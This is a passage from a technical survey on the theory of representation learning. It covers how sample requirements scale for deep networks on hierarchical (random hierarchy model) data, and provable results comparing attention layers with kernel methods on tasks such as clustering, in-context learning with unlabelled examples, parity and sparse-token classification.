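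$$\mathbb E\big[(x_1-\psi(\mu x_1+\sigma g))^2\big],\qquad \mu=\frac kd\sqrt{\frac2\pi},\quad \sigma^2=\frac kd\Big(1-\frac2\pi\cdot\frac kd\Big),$$

where $g$ is standard normal. The decoder therefore sees each coordinate with noise added, and the best $\psi$ shrinks small values towards zero, since they are probably noise. For $p=0.3$ and $k=d$, this lowers the error from 0.363 to 0.256. The formula is proved for a fixed random encoder. In simulations, training all the weights together gave the same error.

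The evidence that further layers help comes from simulation. Kögler and colleagues built a three-layer decoder that copies the steps of approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm for recovering signals. At $d=500$ and $p=0.3$, it reduced the error further, almost to the best value possible with a randomly rotated encoder. An ordinary fully connected deep decoder did no better than the single nonlinearity, so extra layers helped only when they were designed for the task.

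The added layers do not improve the representation, because they do not change what the encoder computes. In all three designs, the encoder applies a random rotation and then takes the sign of each coordinate, and a probe uses only the encoder's output.

### Strings with a hidden tree

Theorists who study deep encoders often use the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. It generates strings from a tree of production rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a short sequence of symbols from the level below. Here is an example with two levels and two rules per symbol:

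$$1\to XX \text{ or } YZ,\qquad 2\to XY \text{ or } ZZ,\qquad 3\to YY \text{ or } ZX,$$

$$X\to aa \text{ or } bc,\qquad Y\to ab \text{ or } ca,\qquad Z\to bb \text{ or } cc .$$

To generate a string, we draw a top symbol at random and apply one of its rules, then do the same to each hidden symbol. The symbol 2 might become $XY$ and then $bcab$. There are 24 possible strings, and a learner receives only their letters.

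The pairs $aa$ and $bc$ look unrelated, but both come from $X$. They therefore have the same effect on the rest of the string, which shows in how often each letter comes third:

| First two letters | Third letter $a$ | Third letter $b$ | Third letter $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $aa$ or $bc$ | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| $ab$ or $ca$ | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| $bb$ or $cc$ | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Grouping pairs with the same frequencies recovers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ without labels. With 600 strings, about 100 start with each pair, so the standard error of a frequency is at most 5 percentage points, well below the 25-point differences between groups.

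The learner can then replace every pair by its group, so that $bcab$ and $aaca$ both become $XY$. In a taller tree it would repeat the procedure on the shorter strings. Here it must stop, because all six hidden pairs are equally common and have no surrounding symbols to compare. The learner cannot tell from unlabelled strings that $XX$ and $YZ$ share a top symbol, but one label for each of the six pairs is enough.

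### How the number of samples grows

In general, suppose each level has $v$ symbols and each symbol has $r$ rules, each producing a sequence of $s$ symbols. After $L$ levels, a string has $d=s^L$ letters. No two rules produce the same sequence, so the rules use a fraction $\varphi=r/v^{s-1}$ of all sequences of length $s$. The rules are drawn at random and then kept fixed.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculate how strongly two letters correlate when their closest common ancestor is $\ell$ levels up. Over random choices of rules, the mean squared correlation is about

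$$\frac{1-\varphi}{v^3\,r^{2\ell-1}} ,$$

while estimating it from $n$ strings adds noise with a mean square of $1/(v^2n)$. The correlation stands out from the noise when

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{v\,r^{2\ell-1}}{1-\varphi}.$$

The exponent is the number of rules on the path between the two letters, which consists of the ancestor's rule and $\ell-1$ more on each side. Each rule multiplies the number of samples needed by $r$, because the learner cannot yet tell $r$ alternatives apart.

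To group the lowest sequences, the learner compares each one with a letter in a neighbouring sequence. The path between them passes through three rules, so this first step needs about $vr^3$ strings. Higher hidden symbols lie further from the letters, and the number of strings needed to find them depends on how much the learner can shorten the path by using symbols it has already found.

These thresholds come from a scaling argument about correlations. Cagnetta and Wyart tested whether networks follow them by training three-layer transformers to predict the last letter of a string, with $L=3$, $s=2$, $v=32$ and $r=8$. The predicted thresholds are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million training strings, and the loss fell in steps near these sizes. When they shortened the visible context to cover only $\ell$ levels of the tree, the loss stopped falling after $\ell$ such steps.

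Cagnetta and Wyart also examined the hidden layers of four-layer convolutional networks. Above the predicted number of samples, a layer's output no longer changed when they swapped one of a hidden symbol's rules for another, but it still changed when they replaced the symbol itself, so the layer represented the hidden symbol. They note that they have not proved that gradient training follows the grouping strategy.

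### Sharing weights shortens the path

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so once it has learned to group sequences near the letter it predicts, it can group them throughout the string. It can then correlate that letter directly with distant hidden symbols. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* that the convolutional network therefore needs about $vr^{\ell+2}$ strings to find hidden symbols $\ell$ levels up, while a transformer that has to find the groups separately at each position needs about $vr^{2\ell+1}$.

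For $s=2$, $v=16$ and $r=4$, the theory predicts that the excess loss falls as $1/n$ for the convolutional network and as $1/\sqrt n$ for the transformer. Simulations with four layers in each network followed these laws. A third network had the same local connections as the convolutional one but separate weights at each position. Its loss fell as fast as the convolutional network's for the first two steps and then slowed to the transformer's rate. Weight sharing therefore explains most of the difference, and depth explains none of it because the networks were equally deep.

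Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) found the same order of learning in diffusion models trained on such strings (*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*). They used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shortens its input and then expands it. The number of samples needed to satisfy the rules at level $\ell$ grew as $r^{\ell+1}$. With too few samples for the highest level, the model produced strings that were grammatical in short stretches but not as a whole.

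Mei proved earlier that U-Nets can efficiently approximate the ideal denoiser for such trees, but this expressivity result does not give a sample size for learning it. Favero and colleagues derive a sample size from the correlation argument and confirm it by simulation.

### Predicting hidden representations

A learner that predicts letters must detect weaker correlations at each higher level of the tree. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) study a learner that predicts its own hidden symbols instead. After grouping the lowest sequences, it uses the groups as a new alphabet for both the context and the target. The path between context and target again has three rules at every level, so the same $vr^3$ strings should be enough for the whole tree below the top symbol.

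The proof establishes this result, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that counts neighbours and clusters the counts, but it does not cover gradient training. It assumes that all grammatical sequences are about equally common, that different hidden symbols have clearly different neighbours, and that the clustering tolerates small errors.

For networks, the evidence consists of an argument and simulations about data2vec, an existing method in which a student network receives a masked input and predicts the internal activations of a teacher that receives the full input. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. At first, its activations mainly carry information about the masked letters, so the student learns the lowest groups. The teacher's activations then come to encode these groups too, which lets the student learn the next level.

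With $L=4$, $s=2$ and $v=16$, the number of strings data2vec needed grew as $r^{2.8}$, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 in the exponent. Korchinski and colleagues measured success with a small nonlinear probe that predicted the top symbol from the frozen representation. For transformers of the same size that predicted masked letters, the number of strings needed grew as $vr^{L+1}$, or the fifth power of $r$.

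That is still better than the law for transformers that predict only the last letter, which gives the seventh power at $L=4$. This may be because masks can fall anywhere, so hidden symbols in every part of the string have a prediction target nearby.

The next table applies the laws to $s=2$, $v=16$ and $r=4$, leaving out constants and the factor $1/(1-\varphi)$.

| Network and target | Strings needed | $L=4$ | $L=6$ | Basis |
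|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, last letter | $vr^{2L-1}$ | 262,144 | 67 million | Scaling argument and simulations |
| Convolutional network, last letter | $vr^{L+1}$ | 16,384 | 262,144 | Scaling argument and simulations |
| data2vec, own representations | $vr^3$ | 1,024 | 1,024 | Scaling argument and simulations; theorem for clustering |

The transformers in the data2vec comparison differed only in what they predicted, so the gain comes from the objective, as it did for masked linear autoencoders. The $L$ in these laws is also the depth of the tree that generated the data. Testing whether the network has to be deep as well requires training a shallow one on the same strings.

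### Deep and shallow networks on the same trees

The main comparison of this kind uses labels, which can drive the same process. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes this process as grouping, level by level, the sequences that correlate with the task. If the label is the top symbol, it is $L$ rules away from the lowest sequences, and the number of labelled strings needed is about the number of classes times $r^L$.

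In 2023 experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers and fully connected networks with more than $L$ layers matched this law. The law is exponential in $L$ but only polynomial in the string length $d$, because $r^L=d^{\log r/\log s}$. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all possible strings, a number exponential in $d$. With $s=2$, $L=3$ and eight each of symbols, rules and classes, the law for deep networks gives 4,096 labelled strings, out of 16.8 million in total.

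In these simulations, networks succeeded only when they were deep and learned features. Deep networks failed when trained in the regime where the tangent kernel stays fixed, even if their architecture matched the tree.

Another experiment separates expressivity from learnability. The researchers chose the rules so that every sequence was equally common in every class, which removed the correlations between sequences and labels. A deep network could still represent the label as a chain of $L$ simple functions, but deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all strings.

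A theorem about gradient training now covers the successful case. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) train a convolutional network with $L$ layers one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the letters. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first group of symbols it receives. Under mild conditions on the rules, the network learns the task from $r^L$ labelled strings, up to smaller factors.

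Each layer in their construction consists of fixed random features followed by a trained linear map, so training a single layer is ordinary ridge regression. But the whole network is not a kernel method, because each layer receives the trained output of the one below. Two strings that differ only in their low-level rules become nearly identical before they reach the next layer.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially many samples on this model, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem does not complete a separation between deep and shallow networks. According to their review of earlier work, most proofs that depth helps concern expressivity, and the separations that cover training compare only two-layer networks with three-layer ones.

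The experiments on shallow networks are also limited. The two-layer networks learned trees with $L=2$, so the tests varied the number of symbols but not the length of the strings. The experiments also used $r=v^{s-1}$, which makes $\varphi=1$. Every string is then equally likely, so the letters are independent and unlabelled data contains no information about the tree. The clearest evidence that depth helps therefore comes from data on which unsupervised pretraining would be useless.

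For $\varphi<1$, unlabelled strings contain information about the tree, and the studies above show deep networks recovering it. These studies do not prove a separation, which would require showing that a shallower network or a kernel method needs more unlabelled samples.

### Are the data made for deep networks?

These data suit deep networks by construction. The tree has a fixed shape, no sequence is ambiguous, and all rules are equally likely. The convolutional networks use filters of exactly length $s$. Real sentences have trees of varying shape, ambiguous words and recursive rules. Success on these data could simply reflect this match between data and network.

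Cagnetta and Wyart tested the correlation argument on real text, which was not generated from a tree they had chosen. In Shakespeare's plays, correlations between characters of text fall with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. Since sampling noise falls with data size $n$ as $1/\sqrt n$, a model should be able to use context up to a distance of about $n^{1/2.8}$. Doubling the usable context then takes about seven times as much text. They trained transformers with different context lengths, and the loss levelled off at data sizes that followed this rule. Wikipedia articles gave a similar result.

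Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extend the test to whole tokens and do without an artificial grammar. Suppose that correlations between tokens fall as $t^{-\beta}$, and that the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as $t^{-\gamma}$ when the context grows. If the usable context is the bottleneck, the excess loss after training on $n$ tokens falls as

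$$n^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} .$$

The researchers estimated $\gamma$ as 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They measured $\beta$ from the same texts, so the formula has no free parameters. It closely predicted how the loss of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers fell with more data.

A loss that falls as a power of $n$ is only weak evidence of a hidden tree, because the paper cites work that finds such laws for random walks on graphs, where the data contain no power laws. Correctly predicting the exponent from independent measurements is stronger evidence, but it supports the role of correlations more than the need for depth. The formula assumes that the model quickly learns everything within its usable context. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail at this, because the number of possible contexts grows so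 fast with length.

For images, the evidence is less precise. Favero and colleagues report that diffusion models trained on ImageNet, like those trained on web text, produce samples that are coherent over longer distances as training continues. The 2023 paper estimates that learning CIFAR-10 should take about 1,000 to 30,000 labelled images if $L=3$ and $r$ is between 5 and 15. Modern networks do need about that many, but this agreement is weak evidence because $L$ and $r$ are guesses and the range is so wide.

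## Whether attention helps

Esser and colleagues also asked whether attention provably beats kernel methods on unlabelled data. The results on transformers for hierarchical strings and for images paired with text do not settle this, because they include no lower bound for kernels. Most theory of how attention layers learn concerns specialised problems with labelled data.

### A weighted average with weights from the input

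An attention layer receives a sequence of $N$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, called tokens, each of which might stand for a word or an image patch. In its simplest form it has one trained vector $q$, the query, and returns

$$f(X)=\sum_{k=1}^N w_k\,x_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{q^\top x_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{q^\top x_j/\tau}} .$$

In a full transformer every token produces its own query, and a layer computes several such averages side by side, called heads.

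Suppose each token has two coordinates, a marker and a content, and let $q=(1,0)$ and $\tau=1$. The two sequences below have the same contents, but the marker has moved from the first token to the second.

| Tokens | Weights | Average content |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,5),\ (0,1),\ (0,-1)$ | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 4.55 |
| $(0,5),\ (3,1),\ (0,-1)$ | 0.05, 0.91, 0.05 | 1.09 |

A linear predictor on the whole sequence cannot use the marker to select a token's content, because it gives the first token's content the same weight in both sequences. A nonlinear kernel can do so if one of its features is the sum over tokens of marker times content, which equals 15 for the first sequence and 3 for the second. But a kernel cannot learn which direction is the marker, so it needs features for every possible direction, whereas an attention layer only has to learn the $d$ numbers in $q$.

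These extra features are practical for linear attention, which drops the exponential and the normalisation. Since $\sum_k(q^\top x_k)\,x_k=\big(\sum_k x_kx_k^\top\big)q$, the entries of one $d\times d$ matrix are enough for every query. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) similarly relaxes the training of linear attention to linear regression, which amounts to adding extra heads. For softmax attention, no finite list of features covers every query exactly.

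An attention layer also processes every token in the same way and sums the results. A kernel can have this form of weight sharing too, so a fair test of attention has to separate the benefit of training the query from the benefit of weight sharing.

### Masked prediction with position-only weights

The Potts model of statistical physics describes sequences of $N$ sites, each with one of $C$ colours. If $s_j$ is the colour of site $j$, the probability that a hidden site $i$ has colour $c$ is proportional to

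$$\exp\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}\,U_{c\,s_j}\Big),$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the coupling between two sites and $U$ is a table of how well colours go together. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, show that a simplified layer called factored attention has exactly this form. Its weights $A_{ij}$ depend only on the positions, and a trained matrix $V$ acts only on the colours, so $A$ corresponds to $J$ and $V$ to $U$. Training it by masked prediction is then the same as pseudo-likelihood, an established way to estimate couplings. The estimates converge to the true couplings as $n$ grows, provided attention weights can represent them.

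The experiment compared factored attention with other networks. With $N=C=20$ and 3,000 sequences, one layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible test loss and recovered the couplings. An ordinary one-layer transformer did not reach that loss. An ordinary three-layer transformer did better than the one-layer version, but its attention maps were harder to interpret.

The winning layer uses the same weights for every sequence, so data-dependent averaging does not explain its success. Logistic regression on indicators such as "site 7 is green" can represent the same predictions with 152,000 coefficients, while factored attention needs about 780 because all pairs of sites share one colour table. If the table were known, one could build it into a kernel's features and fit only the couplings. Learning the table from data might take fewer samples than using a kernel, but Rende and colleagues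 do not prove a lower bound that would show this.

To calculate how the error depends on $n$, they replace the colours with Gaussian numbers, which turns training into ridge regression. The test loss rises with more data until $n=N$, then falls. Wortsman and colleagues note that their masked regression can also be read as factored attention with $V$ fixed to the identity. Both exact calculations therefore describe a linear method on fixed features, which is a kernel method.

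### Vision transformers under two objectives

Position-only weights fail when the positions that belong together vary between images. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies several kinds of images, each of which divides the $N$ patches into areas differently. All patches in an area show the same feature, multiplied by a random strength. One area, the global one, covers many more patches than any local area. The network is a single softmax attention layer with one trained matrix, which starts at zero, so every patch first attends equally to all the others.

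They prove that gradient descent on the masked reconstruction loss brings this loss close to its minimum. Each hidden patch then puts nearly all its attention on the visible patches of its own area. For a patch in a small local area, training may first have to undo a bias towards the global area. Let $a$ be the attention it pays to its own area and $g$ the attention it pays to the global one. Early in training, the score for its own area rises at a rate of about $a(1-a)^2$, and the score for the global area falls at a rate of about

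$$g\,\big[g(1-g)+a(1-a)\big].$$

If 10 of 10,000 patches are visible and in the local area, and 1,000 are visible and in the global area, then $a=0.001$ and $g=0.1$, and the rates are 0.001 and 0.009. The network therefore learns to ignore the global feature before it learns the right feature. If $a$ is well above $g^2$, it learns the right feature directly.

The theorem does not compare attention with a kernel method, and even a linear method would come close on these data. All features are perpendicular to one another, and masking sets hidden patches to zero. A linear method can therefore predict a patch by adding up the visible patches, projecting the sum onto the features that can appear at that patch's position, and dividing by the expected number of visible patches in the area. The only error comes from variation in the number of visible patches. For an area of 100 patches, half of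 them hidden on average, the squared error is about 1% of the patch's squared length. This predictor needs a separate matrix for each position, but least squares on the summed patches can fit it. Attention removes the remaining error because its weights sum to one.

Nearly the same network converges to a different solution under a contrastive loss. Every patch attends to the global area, even if that area is only slightly dominant. The loss still approaches its minimum because one shared feature is enough to match the two halves of a positive pair. A probe on the resulting representation could be used to distinguish the kinds of image, but not to recover the strength of a local feature. Huang and colleagues also measured how much attention varies between patches in the last layers of large trained models. It varied more in a masked autoencoder than in two joint-embedding models (MoCo and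 DINO) or a supervised transformer.

Both guarantees assume unlimited data. The two theorems use almost the same architecture, so their results again differ because of the objective.

### Clustering

Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, train attention on tokens from two equally common Gaussian clusters, whose centres are perpendicular and of length 1. Two linear heads with trained vectors $q_0$ and $q_1$ reconstruct each token from the whole sequence:

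$$\hat x_i=\frac{2\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N x_i^\top\big(q_0q_0^\top+q_1q_1^\top\big)x_k\;x_k .$$

With unlimited data and noiseless clusters, gradient descent provably takes $q_0$ and $q_1$ to the two centres, up to sign. The proof requires each vector to start perpendicular to the other head's centre, so choosing the start requires knowing the centres. Some such condition is needed because rotating $q_0$ and $q_1$ together within their plane does not change the sum in brackets in the formula, so two heads at 45 degrees to the centres reconstruct the tokens equally well. The loss determines the plane of the centres but not the centres themselves, and PCA on the tokens would find the same plane. In simulations, adding a penalty that pushes the heads apart removes the need for the special start.

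The paper also shows that an attention layer with no trained weights can move tokens towards the centres of their clusters, even when the centres differ between sequences. A kernel method could use the output of this fixed layer as its features.

He, Chen and colleagues prove in *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering* (2025) that softmax attention can approximate both steps of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning points to clusters and recomputing the centres. With enough pretraining data and a suitable start, transformers reach the best possible error rate for this problem. However, Maulen-Soto and colleagues point out that the training assumes known cluster labels.

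### Unlabelled examples in the prompt

A transformer can also receive a whole data set as its input sequence and label a new point without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, ask when such a model benefits from examples without labels. Each prompt holds $n$ examples of the form

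$$x_i=y_i\,\mu+\xi_i,\qquad y_i=\pm1,\qquad \xi_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $\mu$ is a random direction of length 1, drawn anew for every prompt. Only $n_L$ of the examples show their label, and the others show 0. Pretraining on many prompts uses the true label of the new point as its target, so it is supervised. Unlabelled data appear only inside the prompt.

The best single layer of linear attention provably classifies $x$ by the sign of $x^\top\hat\mu$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average of $y_ix_i$ over the labelled examples. This is the best classifier when only the labelled examples are available, and it ignores the unlabelled ones.

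A single attention layer cannot benefit from the unlabelled examples because of a symmetry. Let $X$ have the examples as rows, and let $y$ list the visible labels. The unlabelled examples contribute through $X^\top X$, which is about $n(\mu\mu^\top+\sigma^2I)$ for large $n$. Changing the sign of $\mu$ leaves this matrix unchanged but reverses every correct label. The matrix can therefore help only when multiplied by something that depends on the labels, such as $X^\top y$, and a single layer cannot form that product.

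Two layers can. The first gives every example a provisional label by replacing $y$ with $y+cXX^\top y$, and the second averages again:

$$X^\top\big(y+cXX^\top y\big)=\big(I+cX^\top X\big)X^\top y .$$

With $c=-1/(n\sigma^2)$, this is proportional to $(X^\top X/n-\sigma^2I)\,\hat\mu$, which tends to $\mu\mu^\top\hat\mu$ as $n$ grows. Suppose $\mu=(1,0)$, $\sigma=1$, and a few labels give the poor estimate $\hat\mu=(0.3,\,0.6)$. A classifier based on this estimate is right 67% of the time. The second layer turns the estimate into $(0.3,\,0)$, so the labels only have to determine the sign of the first coordinate, and the accuracy rises to 84%, the best possible.

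If $Q$ is the upper tail probability of the standard normal distribution, the error with unlimited unlabelled examples is

$$Q\Big(\frac1\sigma\Big)+Q\Big(\frac{\sqrt{n_L}}\sigma\Big)-2\,Q\Big(\frac1\sigma\Big)Q\Big(\frac{\sqrt{n_L}}\sigma\Big).$$

For $d=10$, $\sigma=1$ and ten labels, the error is 15.9%, compared with about 24% from the labels alone. The theorem for finite $n$ is weaker because it requires $n_L\ge 8d\sigma^2$, which is 80 labels in this example, and 80 labels alone already give an error of about 17%.

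With more layers, the model can compute higher powers of $X^\top X$. A layer that replaces $X$ with $XX^\top X$ triples the exponent, so five layers can reach the 80th power. Multiplying by such a high power leaves mostly the leading eigenvector, which for these data is the first principal direction. A deep linear attention model can therefore run PCA on the prompt and use the labels to choose the sign. The proofs show that suitable weights exist and bound the error of the best ones, but they do not show that training a multi-layer model finds them.

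In experiments with $d=10$ and ten labelled examples, adding unlabelled examples (up to about 10,000) did not help a one-layer model. A two-layer model achieved most of the possible gain, and a five-layer model closely matched the estimator based on the leading eigenvector. The reported accuracies are the best of ten training runs. Softmax attention did worse than linear attention at the same depth, and a full transformer, which also has fully connected layers, did best.

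The two-layer model is compared only with shallower attention models and classical estimators. Its solution combines just two fixed features of the prompt, $x^\top X^\top y$ and $x^\top X^\top XX^\top y$, so a kernel could reproduce it by fitting their relative weight. The result therefore shows that a second attention layer helps, but not that attention beats fixed features.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea on TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables. They gave it 10 labelled and 10 unlabelled rows and fed its own predictions back as provisional labels. Over 17 data sets, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.2% after five rounds, though accuracy fell slightly on two. The four largest gains came on data sets where one class was much more common than the other. On each of those four, always predicting the more common class would still have been more accurate than the final model,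 so part of the gain may only reflect a shift towards that class.

### Parity, with labels

Attention can be compared with kernels more directly when the data have labels. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, consider inputs of $d$ random signs whose label is $-x_ix_j$ for two unknown positions. Each position has a fixed random vector $v_i$ with $p$ coordinates. Two heads with trained queries $q$ and $\tilde q$ compute weights from these vectors alone, and the network returns minus the product of the two weighted averages. If $p\ge(\log d)^4$, one gradient step on the population loss is enough for each head to find one of the two positions.

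The network trains only $2p$ numbers, while fully connected networks need at least on the order of $d$. With natural logarithms, $(\log d)^4$ exceeds $d$ until $d$ reaches about 5,500, so the saving is asymptotic. But in experiments with $d$ up to 512, at most 100 coordinates were enough.

The saving comes from scoring all positions with the same short query. The weights do not depend on the signs in the input, so this is again position-only attention. A kernel cannot match the parameter count, because the $d(d-1)/2$ possible labels are uncorrelated with one another. By the same counting that gave the $1-k/T$ bound, a linear predictor on $K$ fixed features has an average squared error of at least

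$$1-\frac{K}{d(d-1)/2} .$$

This separation in the number of trained parameters does not carry over to the number of samples. A kernel predictor combines $n_L$ functions, one per labelled example, so the same bound with $K=n_L$ shows that every kernel needs about 2,500 labels at $d=100$ to reduce the average error to one half. Regression on all products of two signs would need roughly 5,000 to find the rule. The theorem for attention requires $p\,d^4$, or about 45 billion. Han and Ghoshdastidar consider their bound loose, and their network needed far fewer samples in practice. Earlier work they cite proves that fully connected networks without attention, trained with SGD, need only about $d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is fewer than kernels need.

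Two papers from September 2026 concern parities of more bits. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* proves that one attention layer needs exactly $k$ heads to compute the parity of $k$ bits, a result about expressivity. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* cites a lower bound of order $d^k$ samples for learning the parity of $k$ unknown bits out of $d$. The bound assumes an algorithm that uses only noisy correlations with the label, and SGD can do better, as it does for two bits. The paper avoids the difficulty by training a transformer on the parity of the first few bits, storing the result as an extra token, and then adding the next bit.

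Intermediate targets also matter for easier functions, such as the AND or OR of many bits. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) shows that one softmax head learns these functions in a single gradient step when it receives such targets, and that no polynomial-time method can train the same model without them.

### A weak signal in an unknown place

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a task in which the attention weights must depend on the input, whereas parity needs only weights based on position. A negative example consists of $N$ tokens of noise. In a positive example, a signal of strength $\beta$ along a hidden direction $v$ is added to $R$ randomly chosen tokens, much as a lesion may appear anywhere in a scan.

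Attention is compared with two linear classifiers, one on the whole sequence and one on the average token. Averaging shrinks the signal to $\beta R/N$ but the noise along $v$ only to $1/\sqrt N$, so the classifier on the average token needs $\beta$ of order $\sqrt N/R$. An attention layer whose query points along $v$ gives more weight to tokens that contain the signal, and it can succeed with $\beta$ of order $\log N$. For $N=10{,}000$ and $R=1$, $\sqrt N/R$ is 100 and $\log N$ is about 9.

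Barnfield and colleagues also prove that training can find a useful query. When $n_L$ grows in proportion to $d$, two gradient steps give the query a lasting alignment with $v$. They then calculate the exact test error after refitting the output layer.

A kernel that applies the same nonlinear function to every token can also detect weak signals. If $v$ is known, one token with $\beta=7$ shifts the sum of the fourth powers of $v^\top x_k$ over the 10,000 tokens by about 2.7 standard deviations of the noise, but shifts the plain sum by only 0.07. Fixed features with weight sharing can therefore achieve much of the gain over linear classifiers, although longer sequences would require higher powers.

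When $v$ is unknown, the kernel needs features for all directions, about $d^4/24$ of them for fourth powers, while the attention model trains only $2d+1$ parameters. Learning the query should therefore reduce the number of samples needed. Barnfield and colleagues cite proofs that fully connected networks need far more samples than attention on related tasks, but those networks do not share weights between tokens. Isolating the benefit of a trained query would require a lower bound on the number of samples needed by kernels that share weights in this way.
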